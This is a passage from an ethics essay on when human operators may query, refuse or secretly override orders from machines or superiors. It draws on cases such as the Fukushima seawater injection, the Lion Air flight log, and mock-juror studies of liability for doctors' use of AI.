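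- *To refuse to take part.* She declines to fire but does not stop others from firing. If she is wrong, another operator can take over. If she is right, the victims may die anyway, unless her refusal makes the commander reconsider.

An operator needs much more evidence to refuse an order than to query it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. The operator doubts 20 of those 50, but also 60 of the 950 correct ones, so only 25% of her doubts are right. Suppose also that striking a wrong target kills ten civilians, and that failing to strike a correct one lets the enemy kill ten people.

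A query causes a short delay, which lets a right target escape 2% of the time. The check finds half of the errors and never cancels a correct strike. Over the 80 doubtful cases, the results are:

| What she does | Deaths from wrong strikes | Deaths from missed targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Always queries | 100 | 12 | 112 |

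On these figures, the objection is right that she should not refuse on her doubts alone, but she should query whenever she has them. Querying only the doubtful targets would lead to 412 deaths overall. The extra delays from querying all 1,000 would raise that to 440, which is still fewer than the 500 deaths if she never queried. An officer therefore needs some particular reason to query, though it can be a weak one.

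Asking can give a subordinate knowledge she lacked, and the answer should change what she does next. If the commander replies that a patrol saw armed men enter an hour ago, she has much less reason to doubt the order. If he replies that he knows it is still a working clinic and does not care, an order that looked ordinary has become manifestly unlawful.

The hardest objection to answer is that the system is confident, so she should fire. Her doubt is only 25% likely to be right, and if every death counts equally, firing would mean fewer deaths on average. But if she thinks that killing a civilian herself is more than three times as bad as failing to prevent a death, a 25% chance is enough to refuse. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. If her commander had time to check and chose not to, she has a further reason to refuse.

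### The Nevada nurse

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, had to object to an order although he had no authority to choose another treatment. *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, an Associated Press story (Perrone, 2025), describes a computer alert that a newly arrived patient might have sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill. The hospital's protocol required Hart to give her a large dose of intravenous fluid immediately. He examined her and found that she was on dialysis, which meant her kidneys could not clear that much fluid quickly. He reported this to the supervising nurse, who told him to follow the protocol. A nearby physician then intervened, and the patient received a slow infusion instead.

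Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* adds that the patient was elderly, with dangerously low blood pressure and a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Hart warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs, and when the supervisor insisted, he refused. In this account, the physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure, instead of fluids. The two versions differ on the treatment, both seem to rest mainly on Hart's recollection, and the hospital would not discuss the case. Both say that he raised a specific danger with his supervisor and that the supervisor told him to go ahead.

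The alert may have been correct, since neither account establishes whether the woman had sepsis. Hart did not need to prove that she hadn't, because he objected that the standard response to the alert was dangerous for someone with her kidneys. Anyone could see her catheter, and it bore directly on the treatment. He therefore had much stronger grounds than a drone operator with a vague doubt about a building.

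His first duty was to examine the patient before treating her, and his second was to tell the supervisor exactly what he had found. Once the supervisor insisted, he also had good reason to decline to give the fluid himself. Unlike the drone operator, he could consult someone who knew enough to decide, and doing so would take only a minute or two.

But refusing was not enough, because very low blood pressure can also kill. Hart could not prescribe a different drug, so his remaining duty was to get a physician to the bedside at once. In both accounts the physician happened to be close by, and neither describes Hart calling for one. If nobody had overheard, he would have had to call. While waiting, he could have kept monitoring the woman and had the equipment ready for whatever the physician ordered.

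Nurses do not have a duty to object to every doubtful alert. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false positives, and that staff had to evaluate each one. A nurse who called a physician about all of them would neglect patients who needed her. She should object before treatment starts if an alert leads to a dangerous treatment, but she can wait to complain to managers about alerts that waste a few minutes.

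Nurses may also be punished for objecting, and Perrone reports that the union National Nurses United wants protection from discipline for those who disregard automated advice. A nurse in Hart's position who fears discipline might be tempted to hang the bag of fluid as ordered and quietly turn the drip down. That could spare the patient's lungs, but the next doctor to read the chart would think the patient had received the full dose.

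## Overrides hidden from the controlling authority

A nurse who secretly turns down a drip may have an excellent reason for the override but a poor one for hiding it. Whether hiding it is justified depends on how she hides it, for how long, and who relies on the false information in the meantime.

### Five ways to hide an override

Suppose a computer at a waterworks keeps a pump running, and Tom, the night operator, smells diesel in the water. The town's tanks hold a day's supply of clean water, so he switches the pump off, although a rule forbids it. He can hide this from his managers in five ways:

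- *Not announcing it.* He could phone the manager on call, but he doesn't.
- *Leaving it out of a report.* He writes up his shift in the morning and does not mention the pump.
- *Stating a falsehood.* A manager asks why the pump stopped, and Tom says that it cut out by itself.
- *Sham compliance.* The manager phones during the night and tells him to restart the pump. Tom says he is doing so and leaves it off.
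- *Erasing the traces.* He deletes the entry from the pump's event log.

If Tom stays silent, his managers can still find out by asking him or looking at the pump. A false answer gives them a reason to stop looking. If he deletes the log entry, even a suspicious manager may never learn what happened, and Tom cannot easily undo the deletion if he changes his mind.

An omission can mislead as much as a lie if readers expect the report to be complete. If the shift report has a box for manual interventions and Tom leaves it empty, he knows his managers will conclude that there were none. Leaving it empty misleads no one if nobody uses the report to check for interventions.

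An override is not hidden if it goes unreported by accident. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of a Japanese government inquiry's interim report, describes such a case. At 02:42 on 13 March 2011, operators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shut down a cooling system in Unit 3 that had started automatically the day before. They feared it would break and expected another pump to take over, but that pump was too weak to force water into the reactor. The operators had consulted colleagues in the plant's emergency centre, who agreed but did not pass the news on.

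The plant's manager learned of the shutdown only at 03:55. A section chief then misheard "shudo teishi" (manual stop) as "jido teishi" (automatic stop), so head office believed the machine had shut itself down. Nobody had tried to hide anything, but for 73 minutes the people in charge wrongly thought the reactor still had cooling.

Secrecy during an emergency needs a different defence from secrecy afterwards. During the night, Tom can argue that if his manager had known, he would have turned the pump back on and sent diesel into people's kitchens. By noon a laboratory has confirmed the diesel, and nobody would restart the pump. Tom's silence then no longer protects the town's water. If he still says nothing, he is protecting his job, a colleague, or his freedom to do the same again, though those motives may deserve sympathy.

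### Seawater at Fukushima

The best-known hidden override happened at the same plant a few hours before the Unit 3 shutdown, when Masao Yoshida, the plant manager, pretended to obey an order. The order came from people, not a machine, but an officer who pretended to obey a computer would deceive her superiors in the same way.

An earthquake and tsunami had cut the plant's power on 11 March, and Unit 1 had lost its cooling. Fire engines pumped in about 80 tons of fresh water, but the supply was running out and the flow stopped at 14:53 on 12 March. Seawater can ruin a reactor permanently, but the president of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the plant, had approved its use around noon, according to TEPCO's *The Decision to Inject Seawater Which Would Lead to the Decommissioning*.

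At 15:36, just before the seawater hoses were ready, an explosion in the reactor building damaged them. Workers laid several hundred metres of new hose among radioactive debris as it grew dark. At 17:55 the industry minister, Banri Kaieda, used his powers under the reactor law to order TEPCO to fill the reactor with seawater.

The inquiry and TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* give the following sequence:

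- *19:04:* Seawater began to flow. TEPCO told the nuclear regulator two minutes later.
- *By 19:15:* The government's emergency centre phoned the news to officials in the basement of the prime minister's office. Nobody took it up to the fifth floor, where the prime minister, Naoto Kan, had been meeting his advisers and Ichiro Takekuro, TEPCO's liaison.
- *About 19:25:* Takekuro, who thought the hoses were still broken, phoned Yoshida with questions from the meeting. When he learned that the pumping had started, he asked Yoshida to stop, because the prime minister had not yet approved it.
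- *The next few minutes:* Yoshida consulted head office and Sakae Muto, an executive vice president, by video link. They answered that they had no option but to suspend the pumping. Yoshida called over the man in charge of it and told him, too quietly for the microphone to pick up, that he was about to order a stop and that the man must not stop. Then he gave the order loudly enough for the whole emergency room to hear.
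- *19:27:* TEPCO told the government's emergency centre that the pumping had stopped.
- *20:20:* Kan had by now given his approval, and Takekuro had passed it on. Yoshida ordered the room to resume pumping and reported the restart to head office and the government. TEPCO described the earlier pumping as a test.

Apparently nobody in the prime minister's office had ordered a stop. According to the inquiry, Kan asked whether seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction, and the head of the Nuclear Safety Commission told him not to worry much about it. This account was provisional because the inquiry had not yet interviewed Kan. Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, was not at the meeting, but people who were had told him that everyone agreed on the urgency. In the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (2011), he said he was "completely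 baffled" by Takekuro's impression.

Yoshida had good grounds for continuing. The reactor had just gone more than four hours without water, and nobody could tell him how long a new pause would last. The president's approval and the minister's order both supported him. His superiors had heard him and said no, which normally counts heavily against an officer. But they were waiting for the prime minister to decide and had not themselves concluded that stopping was safe.

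The pumping may have achieved less than people later supposed. The inquiry thought the core had probably suffered considerable damage by the previous evening, and TEPCO found years later that some of the fire engines' water had run off into other pipes. This makes it harder to claim that Yoshida's deception saved the reactor, but it does not weaken his justification, since he could not have known about the pipes.

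### Ten weeks of a false record

The deception had no political effect until May, when people began to examine the timeline. On 21 May TEPCO and the government announced that the company had suspended the seawater injection for 55 minutes. The Japan Times' *Tepco now says reactor seawater injection wasn't halted* (2011) describes media reports that Kan had ordered the halt and suggestions that the halt might have made the accident worse. Kan denied giving the order. On 23 May opposition leader Sadakazu Tanigaki criticised him in parliament for his handling of the matter.

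Kan did not know that the stoppage he was defending himself over had never happened. Edano told reporters that he, Kan and Kaieda had learned of the supposed stoppage long afterwards. He had read about it in a memo in late April or early May, and had accepted it because it was based on TEPCO's own report. TEPCO also included the false starting time of 20:20 in a legally required analysis of the accident that it submitted on 23 May, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Nuke plant manager ignores bosses, pumps in seawater after order to halt*.

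When TEPCO questioned Yoshida on 24 and 25 May, he told the truth. He said he wanted to report the facts because the International Atomic Energy Agency was investigating and other countries would draw lessons from the accident. The company published the correction on 26 May.

It is unclear whether Yoshida repeated the false account that month. Asahi Shimbun reports TEPCO put together its timeline from head-office staff and memos without checking with the plant. But a journalist at Edano's press conference said TEPCO had just attributed the announcement to an answer from Yoshida. Either way, he had falsely reported a restart on the night and did not correct it for more than ten weeks.

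TEPCO judged Yoshida's override separately from his failure to report it promptly. *TEPCO continued seawater injection at reactor without interruption* (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, 2011) reports that Muto, who had helped to tell Yoshida to stop, called the decision "technically reasonable" but said that the company might punish him for not reporting the facts promptly. TEPCO later reprimanded Yoshida. Kenji Sumita, a nuclear engineer, told Asahi Shimbun that people would naturally begin to doubt the company's other records. Such doubt was a serious problem because investigators were relying on those records to understand three reactor meltdowns.

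### The argument for concealment

A defender of Yoshida's conduct on the night could argue as follows:

1. The override is justified.
2. The controlling authority would cancel it if told.
3. There is no time to change the authority's mind.
4. Deceiving the authority is a lesser wrong than letting the harm happen.

The officer may therefore deceive the authority until the danger has passed.

An officer who hides an override removes the means of correcting it if the first premise is false. The authority's likely refusal should also make her doubt that premise. Suppose officers want to override 100 orders and are right about 70 of them. If they asked first, managers would cancel 24 of the 30 wrong overrides and 14 of the 70 right ones. Only 14 of those 38 cancelled overrides, or about 37%, are right. An override that an officer hides because her managers would cancel it belongs to this group,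 so the 70% rate does not apply to it.

Hiding all 38 would still do more good than harm if each right override prevented more than about 1.7 times as much harm as each wrong one caused, which may well be true in an emergency. A refusal is also weak evidence if the people refusing know nothing relevant. At Fukushima, TEPCO's executives were responding to what they took to be the mood in the prime minister's office, so their answer gave Yoshida little reason to change his mind about the reactor.

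The second premise requires the officer to predict what other people will do, which she may get wrong. Yoshida did not have to guess what his own superiors thought, because he had asked them, but they were guessing about Kan, who gave his approval within the hour. An officer who never asks may end up deceiving people who would have supported her. Some officers will be uncomfortable asking, because after a refusal they can no longer claim that they expected agreement, but that discomfort is not a good reason to avoid asking.

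The third premise does not justify deception by itself, because open refusal takes no longer. Yoshida could have said, "The minister has ordered us to inject seawater, and I will stop when he withdraws the order." To justify faking a stop, one must also show that open refusal would fail. Open refusal often works when only the officer can reach the controls, but it is more likely to fail when superiors can operate the equipment remotely or give the job to somebody else.

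Head office in Tokyo probably could not have stopped a fire engine directly, but it could have telephoned Yoshida's staff or replaced him. An open quarrel would also have taken time while three reactors were failing. Open refusal might therefore have failed, but nobody knows because he did not try it.

The fourth premise compares the deception with the harm, and it is easy to leave out considerations such as the position of subordinates. The Japan Times reported, citing government and company sources, that Yoshida had told workers to disregard the order he was about to give. The man in charge of the pumping then had to choose between the public order and the whispered one. By following the second, he joined in deceiving the company, and if the pumping had caused a disaster, he would have had no written proof that Yoshida had asked for it. An officer can spare her subordinates this by operating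 the control herself or by giving them a signed note that takes responsibility.

Other people also make plans based on what they think has happened. Suppose a nurse fears that a drug will harm her patient and secretly gives half the prescribed dose. The patient does not improve, so the doctor doubles the prescription, and the next nurse gives all of it. The patient now receives four times her earlier dose, because the doctor thought she had been getting the full amount.

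No such harm is on record from the 55 minutes at Fukushima, but it could have occurred. The prime minister's main worry about seawater was that it might restart the nuclear chain reaction, and plant staff decided only at about 20:45 to add boric acid, which helps to prevent this. If instruments had shown signs of a chain reaction at 20:00, engineers in Tokyo would have looked for the cause while believing that the reactor was getting no seawater.

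The argument can still succeed if the officer has strong evidence, the authority could and would reverse the override, open refusal would fail, and the authority's false belief will not endanger anyone else. Even then, it justifies only as much concealment as the override requires. If silence is enough, the officer may not lie. Erasing records of the override is rarely necessary, because people usually examine them after the danger has passed. Yoshida's whispered instruction comes close to meeting these conditions, but his report of a restart at 20:20 does not, because by then the prime minister had approved the seawater injection and nobody wanted to stop it.

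### Whether disobedience has to be open

Philosophers writing about disobedience have mostly discussed citizens, but some of their arguments also apply to officers. John Rawls required civil disobedience to be public because he saw it as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice, but an officer who keeps water flowing into a reactor is not making an appeal. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also discusses people who refuse a direct order on grounds of conscience. He calls covert refusal of this kind conscientious evasion, and gives the example of secretly breaking a law on the return of escaped slaves.

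Concealment is harder to defend against Rawls's more general requirement of publicity, that people must be able to know and accept the principles of justice openly. He was writing about the basic institutions of a society, but the requirement is also a useful test for a workplace. TEPCO could publish a rule that plant managers may refuse to stop cooling water when stopping would endanger the core. If it published a rule that they may pretend to stop, head office would no longer believe any manager who reported a stop, so pretending would not work.

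One could reply that people can openly accept a practice without knowing about each instance of it. Drivers know that the police use unmarked cars, and the cars still catch speeders. A company could similarly announce that managers may deceive head office to prevent a catastrophe if they admit it within a day. But speeders have no good claim to know where the police are, while head office needs accurate reports to send the right help. Under that policy, it would have to check every report from the plant, including the true ones.

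Candice Delmas defends covert disobedience more fully in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). She argues that people facing serious injustice may sometimes act secretly or evasively, as those who helped slaves escape did. If the helpers had announced what they were doing, slave-catchers would have caught the people they were helping.

Her argument covers some officers. Suppose a commander orders a soldier to shoot prisoners, and the soldier lets them escape into a forest and reports them dead. The commander is committed to the killing, so persuasion is hopeless, and he would send a patrol after the prisoners if he learned the truth. The soldier may lie, and may keep lying for years if the truth would still endanger them. TEPCO's executives, by contrast, wanted to save the reactor as much as Yoshida did. An authority that shares the officer's purpose but has the facts wrong is usually worth telling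 about the override, if not at once then soon afterwards.

In *Democratic Legitimacy and Official Discretion* (1992), the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum asks when officials may use their discretion to act against their mandate. On his view, a legitimate mandate gives an official strong reasons not to act on her own idea of good policy, but does not settle every case. Secrecy makes such defiance harder to defend. The people an official answers to can overrule her, dismiss her or change their minds if she refuses openly, but if she pretends to comply, they go on believing that their policy is in force.

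This objection is strongest when the officer disagrees with the authority's values. Suppose a hospital board has decided that patients with equal needs should wait in order of arrival, and a nurse secretly moves parents of young children to the front. Her moral view may be respectable, but the policy was the board's to make, and she has replaced it with her own. Yoshida did not replace anyone's policy that night, since everybody wanted to cool the core. The objection does apply to his later silence, because parliament was relying on a false version of events as it tried to hold the government to account. Gross's demand for openness would also rule out that silence.

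### The Lion Air flight before the crash

An incomplete report can endanger people even if its writer has nothing to hide. The Lion Air crew that flew the faulty 737 MAX from Bali to Jakarta on 28 October 2018 left out facts that might have helped the people who took over the aircraft. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains why.

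Just after take-off, a device that warns of a stall began to shake the captain's control column and continued for about 96 minutes. The software moved the tail three times without input from the pilots, and the co-pilot said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain cut the power to the tail's motor. A few minutes later he switched it on again, saw the nose-down movement return almost immediately, and cut the power for the rest of the flight. The crew turned the trim wheel by hand all the way to Jakarta, with 182 passengers on board.

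After the landing, the crew moved the cut-out switches back to their normal position. The captain spoke to an engineer and entered three problems in the maintenance log: disagreeing airspeed readings, disagreeing altitude readings, and a warning light for the system that makes the controls feel heavier at speed. He did not record the shaking column, the uncommanded movement of the tail or the use of the cut-out switches.

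KNKT attributes this to the captain's incomplete understanding of how the faults and their effects were connected. For example, he believed that the airspeed problem he had already listed had caused the shaking. Other evidence also suggests that he was not trying to hide the trouble with the tail. That night he filed a report to the safety department through the company's electronic system, which mentioned that the automatic trim was "running to the wrong direction", and he sent the same information to the duty manager.

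Neither message mentioned the switches or the shaking column, and the duty manager took the event for a routine fault. The safety department did not process reports outside office hours. It acknowledged this one at about 08:30, roughly two hours after the next flight crashed.

Working from the log, the engineer in Jakarta flushed the pipes that supply the airspeed and altitude instruments, tested the system and released the aircraft. The procedures for the logged faults did not require him to check the misaligned sensor's readings. KNKT thinks the engineers would have learned more if they had found the switches still in the cut-out position. FlightGlobal notes that the next crew might also have been better prepared if they had known that the tail could move on its own.

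A complete entry might not have prevented the crash. The cockpit recorder didn't capture the next crew discussing the faults that were in the log, so they may not have read it closely. The aircraft also lacked a warning message that would have pointed the engineer to the sensor, because of a software error that Boeing had left for a later update. The incomplete entry was one of many failures, and it would be unfair to call it the cause of 189 deaths.

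The captain listed the faults he could name but left out what he had done about them. The case suggests that a useful report should include both. He could have written "The tail kept moving by itself, so I cut the power to its motor" without diagnosing the fault. An officer who overrides a machine without understanding its fault has even more reason to record the override, because someone else may be able to interpret it.

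### When the duty to disclose begins

An officer who has overridden an order may have to tell several people about it at different times. Anyone about to use the equipment has to know first. The Bali captain's most urgent duty was to give the next engineer and crew the important facts before the aircraft flew again. This duty allows almost no delay, even when the officer has good reason to keep the override from her managers.

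A person who justifiably overrides an order should tell the controlling authority as soon as the authority can no longer cancel the override in time to cause the harm. At Fukushima, this point came when Kan's approval reached the plant. Yoshida could then have told head office that the pumping had never stopped. Instead, he staged a restart and created a false record, which he also had a duty to correct before anyone relied on it.

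The best excuse for his silence is that he was managing several failing reactors, and Unit 3 exploded two days later. An honest report might also have led the company to remove him when it most needed him. These reasons could excuse a delay of some days, but not ten weeks, since he needed only to dictate a sentence to an assistant. An officer is also a poor judge of whether the organisation can manage without her, because it protects her to believe that she is indispensable.

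An officer who cannot safely tell her immediate superiors may be able to tell a regulator or a more senior manager. If she can tell nobody yet, she can write a dated note of what she did, when and why. The note commits her to one account before she knows the outcome, which makes it better evidence than an explanation she gives months later. Automatic logs can record some of this, such as the fact that somebody closed a valve, but not the reason.

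### Confidential reporting

Many officers keep quiet because they expect punishment. Confidential reporting schemes try to get the information anyway by keeping the people who learn from a mistake separate from the people who can punish it. The best known is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

The reporting scheme grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington after its crew misunderstood what a clearance allowed them to do. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the scheme but does not run it, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that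 could suspend their licences.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for details. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name to the reporter as proof of filing. They remove names and other identifying facts from the rest and add it to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they can alert the FAA and others who can deal with it.

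The protection has two parts. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the penalty on these conditions:

- The reporter filed within ten days.
- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
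- The FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years.

Although a pilot who knowingly broke a rule to save her passengers can report it in confidence, she cannot count on the waiver, because an override is deliberate. If the emergency clause for pilots covered her act, she broke no rule and does not need the waiver. The waiver does not protect an officer whose override was justified but not permitted, even though she has the strongest motive to hide it.

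The FAA excludes deliberate violations because otherwise an impatient pilot could break a rule on purpose and avoid the penalty by filing a report that evening. A regulator could instead promise to reduce the penalty for a deliberate override that the officer reports promptly and can support with evidence. That would give honest officers a reason to come forward without promising anything to reckless ones, though a frightened officer may not want to risk her licence on how the regulator will assess her evidence.

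Confidential reports are also a poor way to deliver an urgent warning. KNKT says Indonesian rules require airlines to have mandatory, voluntary and confidential reporting systems, and the Bali captain filed a report with his company. The report sat unread until the office opened, and meanwhile another crew boarded the aircraft. A scheme that removes names also cannot easily correct a public record. If Yoshida had described the seawater pumping in an anonymous report about an unnamed plant, engineers elsewhere might have learned from it, but Kan would still have been answering for a stoppage that never took place.

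## Who answers for an override, or for failing to make one

A nurse who follows a wrong alert may do as much harm as one who rejects a right alert, but managers, courts and the public seldom treat the two alike. An officer's decision can turn out in four ways:

| | The machine was right | The machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *She obeyed* | Nobody is hurt, and nobody asks why she obeyed. | People suffer from the machine's error. She can say that she followed the order, which spreads the blame. |
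| *She overrode* | People suffer from her own act. She may have broken a rule as well, and most of the blame falls on her. | She prevented harm but may be unable to prove it, and may still face discipline for breaking a rule. |

People tend to blame an officer more for an override that goes wrong than for obeying a bad order. One reason is that people often judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, as Spranca, Minsk and Baron found in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991). People also find it easier to imagine a different ending when somebody has departed from routine, as Kahneman and Miller argued in *Norm Theory* (1986). Finally, the machine's order is usually on record, so after a failed override everyone can read what the officer should have done, whereas when the officer obeyed a bad order, somebody has to work out what the better choice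 was.

This difference gives officers a reason to obey. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 30% chance that an order is wrong. Obeying a wrong order would kill ten people and overriding a right one would kill two, so she should override if the chance is above 2/12, or about 17%. But if her employer punishes a failed override ten times as severely as failed obedience, overriding is in her own interest only if the chance is above 10/11, or about 91%. At 30%, she is therefore better off obeying, even though overriding would lead to fewer expected deaths.

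If the employer also reprimands her for a successful override as severely as for obeying an order that turns out badly, she is better off obeying unless she is completely certain the order is wrong. The controller at Shady Grove, who feared for his job, had similar incentives.

### Judging the decision by what the officer knew

An employer can remove much of this pressure by judging the decision on the evidence available at the time. In the earlier gas-leak example, a supervisor who saw a 10% chance that the leak was indoors was right to lead 100 people out, although five of them would die if the leak was outdoors. An employer who punished supervisors for bad results would punish that decision nine times out of ten. Supervisors would learn to keep people inside, and the average number of deaths would rise from 4.5 to ten.

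People find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of decisions, including one to operate on a man with a heart condition. The students had all the information the decision-maker had. They rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, although those the researchers asked said outcomes should not count. An inquiry can reduce this bias by asking some of its experts to assess the decision before they learn how it turned out.

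The inquiry should also consider what a competent person in her post would have found out in the time available, as it does with the search for a permitted alternative. A supervisor who ignored a colleague with a gas detector cannot defend herself by saying she had no reading.

The families of the five dead may object that this treats their loss as negligible because the policy was sound. They are owed more than an assurance that the supervisor calculated correctly. Whether or not anybody was at fault, they can receive a full account of what happened and compensation from the company, since it chose the system and profits from the plant. They may also want the supervisor punished, but it would be unjust to punish her for a decision she was right to make.

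The supervisor may owe the families something too. In *Moral Luck* (1981), the philosopher Bernard Williams discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he felt no worse about it than a bystander would. A supervisor who led people into the gas should likewise be willing to meet the families and answer their questions, and an employer or lawyer who forbids this makes the families' loss worse.

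### How mock jurors assign liability

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an early experiment on doctors and AI advice. Each of 2,000 American adults, a nationally representative sample, read one of four stories. An AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed in every version.

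Participants judged the doctor less harshly if he had accepted the AI's advice to provide standard care. Rejecting its advice to provide non-standard care did not protect him in the same way, even though he had then done what most doctors would do. These results suggest that jurors consider both standard practice and the AI's advice, and that they judge a doctor most harshly when he departs from both.

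Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the machine's advice was clearly right or clearly wrong, in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and whom the patient then sued. In one version he had no AI. In others, the AI had missed the problem too, or had found it and he had disagreed. The figures give the share of participants who thought that he had failed in his duty of care:

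| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it and he disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake on the same scan each time. Jurors judged him considerably more harshly when he had disagreed with a correct machine, but agreeing with a mistaken one hardly helped him, since the small differences between the first two rows could easily be chance. This only partly supports the usual view that jurors punish a failed override more and excuse a mistake the machine also made.

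Some participants also learned how often the AI's warnings were false. Among them, the share who blamed the radiologist for disagreeing fell to about 49% in the brain-bleed case but barely changed in the cancer case. If error rates can change a verdict, a defendant must be able to get them from the developer.

Liability may also depend on how a doctor uses the AI. Bernstein and colleagues reported a further experiment in *Nature Health* in 2026, again about a brain bleed that an AI had flagged and a radiologist had missed. About three-quarters of participants found against the radiologist when he looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result already in front of him. Only about half did so when he read the scan both before and after seeing the result. He missed the bleed in both versions, but in the second he had visibly used his own judgement.

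In all three experiments, participants read short stories alone, while real jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses for days and then argue with each other. The stories also all concern a clinician with time to think, so the percentages may not carry over to a pilot or a weapons operator, though the direction of the main result is probably more robust than its size.

### The moral crumple zone

The AI also missed the bleed, but its failure did almost nothing to reduce the blame on the radiologist. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes a worse position, in which the public and institutions assign responsibility for an accident to a human who had little control over an automated system. She compares the human operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the moral and legal damage, which protects the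 reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

Lena, a hypothetical nominal overseer, watches twelve robotic forklifts on one screen in a control room, and her contract makes her responsible for their safe operation. One forklift turns towards a worker, and an alarm sounds two seconds before it will hit him. Lena needs one second to find the right picture and another one and a half to understand it and press the stop button, and the forklift then takes half a second to stop. The total is three seconds, so she could not have saved him however attentive she was. If the company dismisses her for failing to intervene, she is a moral crumple zone in the full sense.

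If the alarm had sounded eight seconds before impact and Lena had been watching a film, she would have had five seconds to spare, and it would be fair to blame her. An inquiry therefore has to ask whether an overseer could see the danger, understand it, and stop it in the time she had, because her title alone does not settle whether she is to blame. Lena's inattention would not clear the company, because people who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching closely, and a manager who assigns twelve forklifts to one person should know that.

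In real cases, responsibility is often shared. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but that its software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever the computer was driving, and had cut the staff in each car from two to one. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the collision.

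The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so Vasquez deserved some of the blame. But prosecutors charged only her. They decided in 2019 that they had no basis for a criminal case against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's idea applies here to how unevenly the authorities distributed the blame.

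The idea can also mislead if people use it to excuse everyone who was near a machine when it failed. The operators at Three Mile Island, one of Elish's own examples, had poor instruments and training, but they had more than an hour and a half to reconsider, and they had much more control than Lena did.

### Dividing responsibility

Suppose a hospital's dosing program reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms and recommends 2.2 times the right dose. The developer has received two complaints about this error but has not warned its customers. The hospital has switched off the warning for unusual doses because staff found it annoying. A nurse tells her supervisor that the dose looks high, and he tells her to trust the program. She gives the dose, and the child dies.

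Any one of the four could have prevented the death, but they answer for different things:

- *The officer* answers for what she noticed, or should have noticed, and for what she did about it. This nurse spoke up, which counts in her favour, but she could also have phoned the pharmacy.
- *The supervisor* answers for the instruction he gave after hearing her concern. He had a specific warning and no evidence against it.
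- *The organisation that runs the system* answers for its settings, staffing and training, and for whether staff can question the machine without being punished for it.
- *The developer* answers for faults it knew about or should have looked for, and for telling customers what the program cannot do.

A court dividing the family's compensation might assign 10% to the nurse, 20% to the supervisor, and 35% each to the hospital and the developer. These shares must total 100% because the family should be paid only once, but moral blame does not have to be divided this way. If two guards each ignore a fire alarm, each is fully to blame for ignoring it, even though the other did the same. Likewise, the developer's silence does not lessen the supervisor's wrongdoing, though it may well have limited what the nurse could have known.

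### RaDonda Vaught

RaDonda Vaught was a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. On 26 December 2017 she had to give a sedative to Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient recovering from a brain bleed who was anxious about a scan. The doctor had prescribed Versed. Vaught went to an automated medicine cabinet, which normally offers a nurse only the drugs on her patient's list, and typed "VE". Nothing suitable appeared, because the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam.

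Vaught used the cabinet's override function, which opened a much longer list, and typed "VE" again. She took the first drug that came up, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She injected it and left, and Murphey died the next day.

The override was one act in a sequence, and the later errors were worse:

- She did not compare the name on the vial with the prescription.
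- She missed the warning on the cap that the drug was a paralysing agent.
- Vecuronium comes as a powder that a nurse has to mix with liquid. Midazolam comes as a liquid, and although the difference struck her as odd, she carried on.
- She did not stay to watch the patient after injecting what she believed was a sedative.

If the nurse had read the label after overriding the cabinet, Murphey would probably have had her scan. The override made the fatal choice possible by removing one check, but the nurse selected the drug. It was also a routine workaround, not an emergency override, since nobody was dying and she could have phoned the pharmacy.

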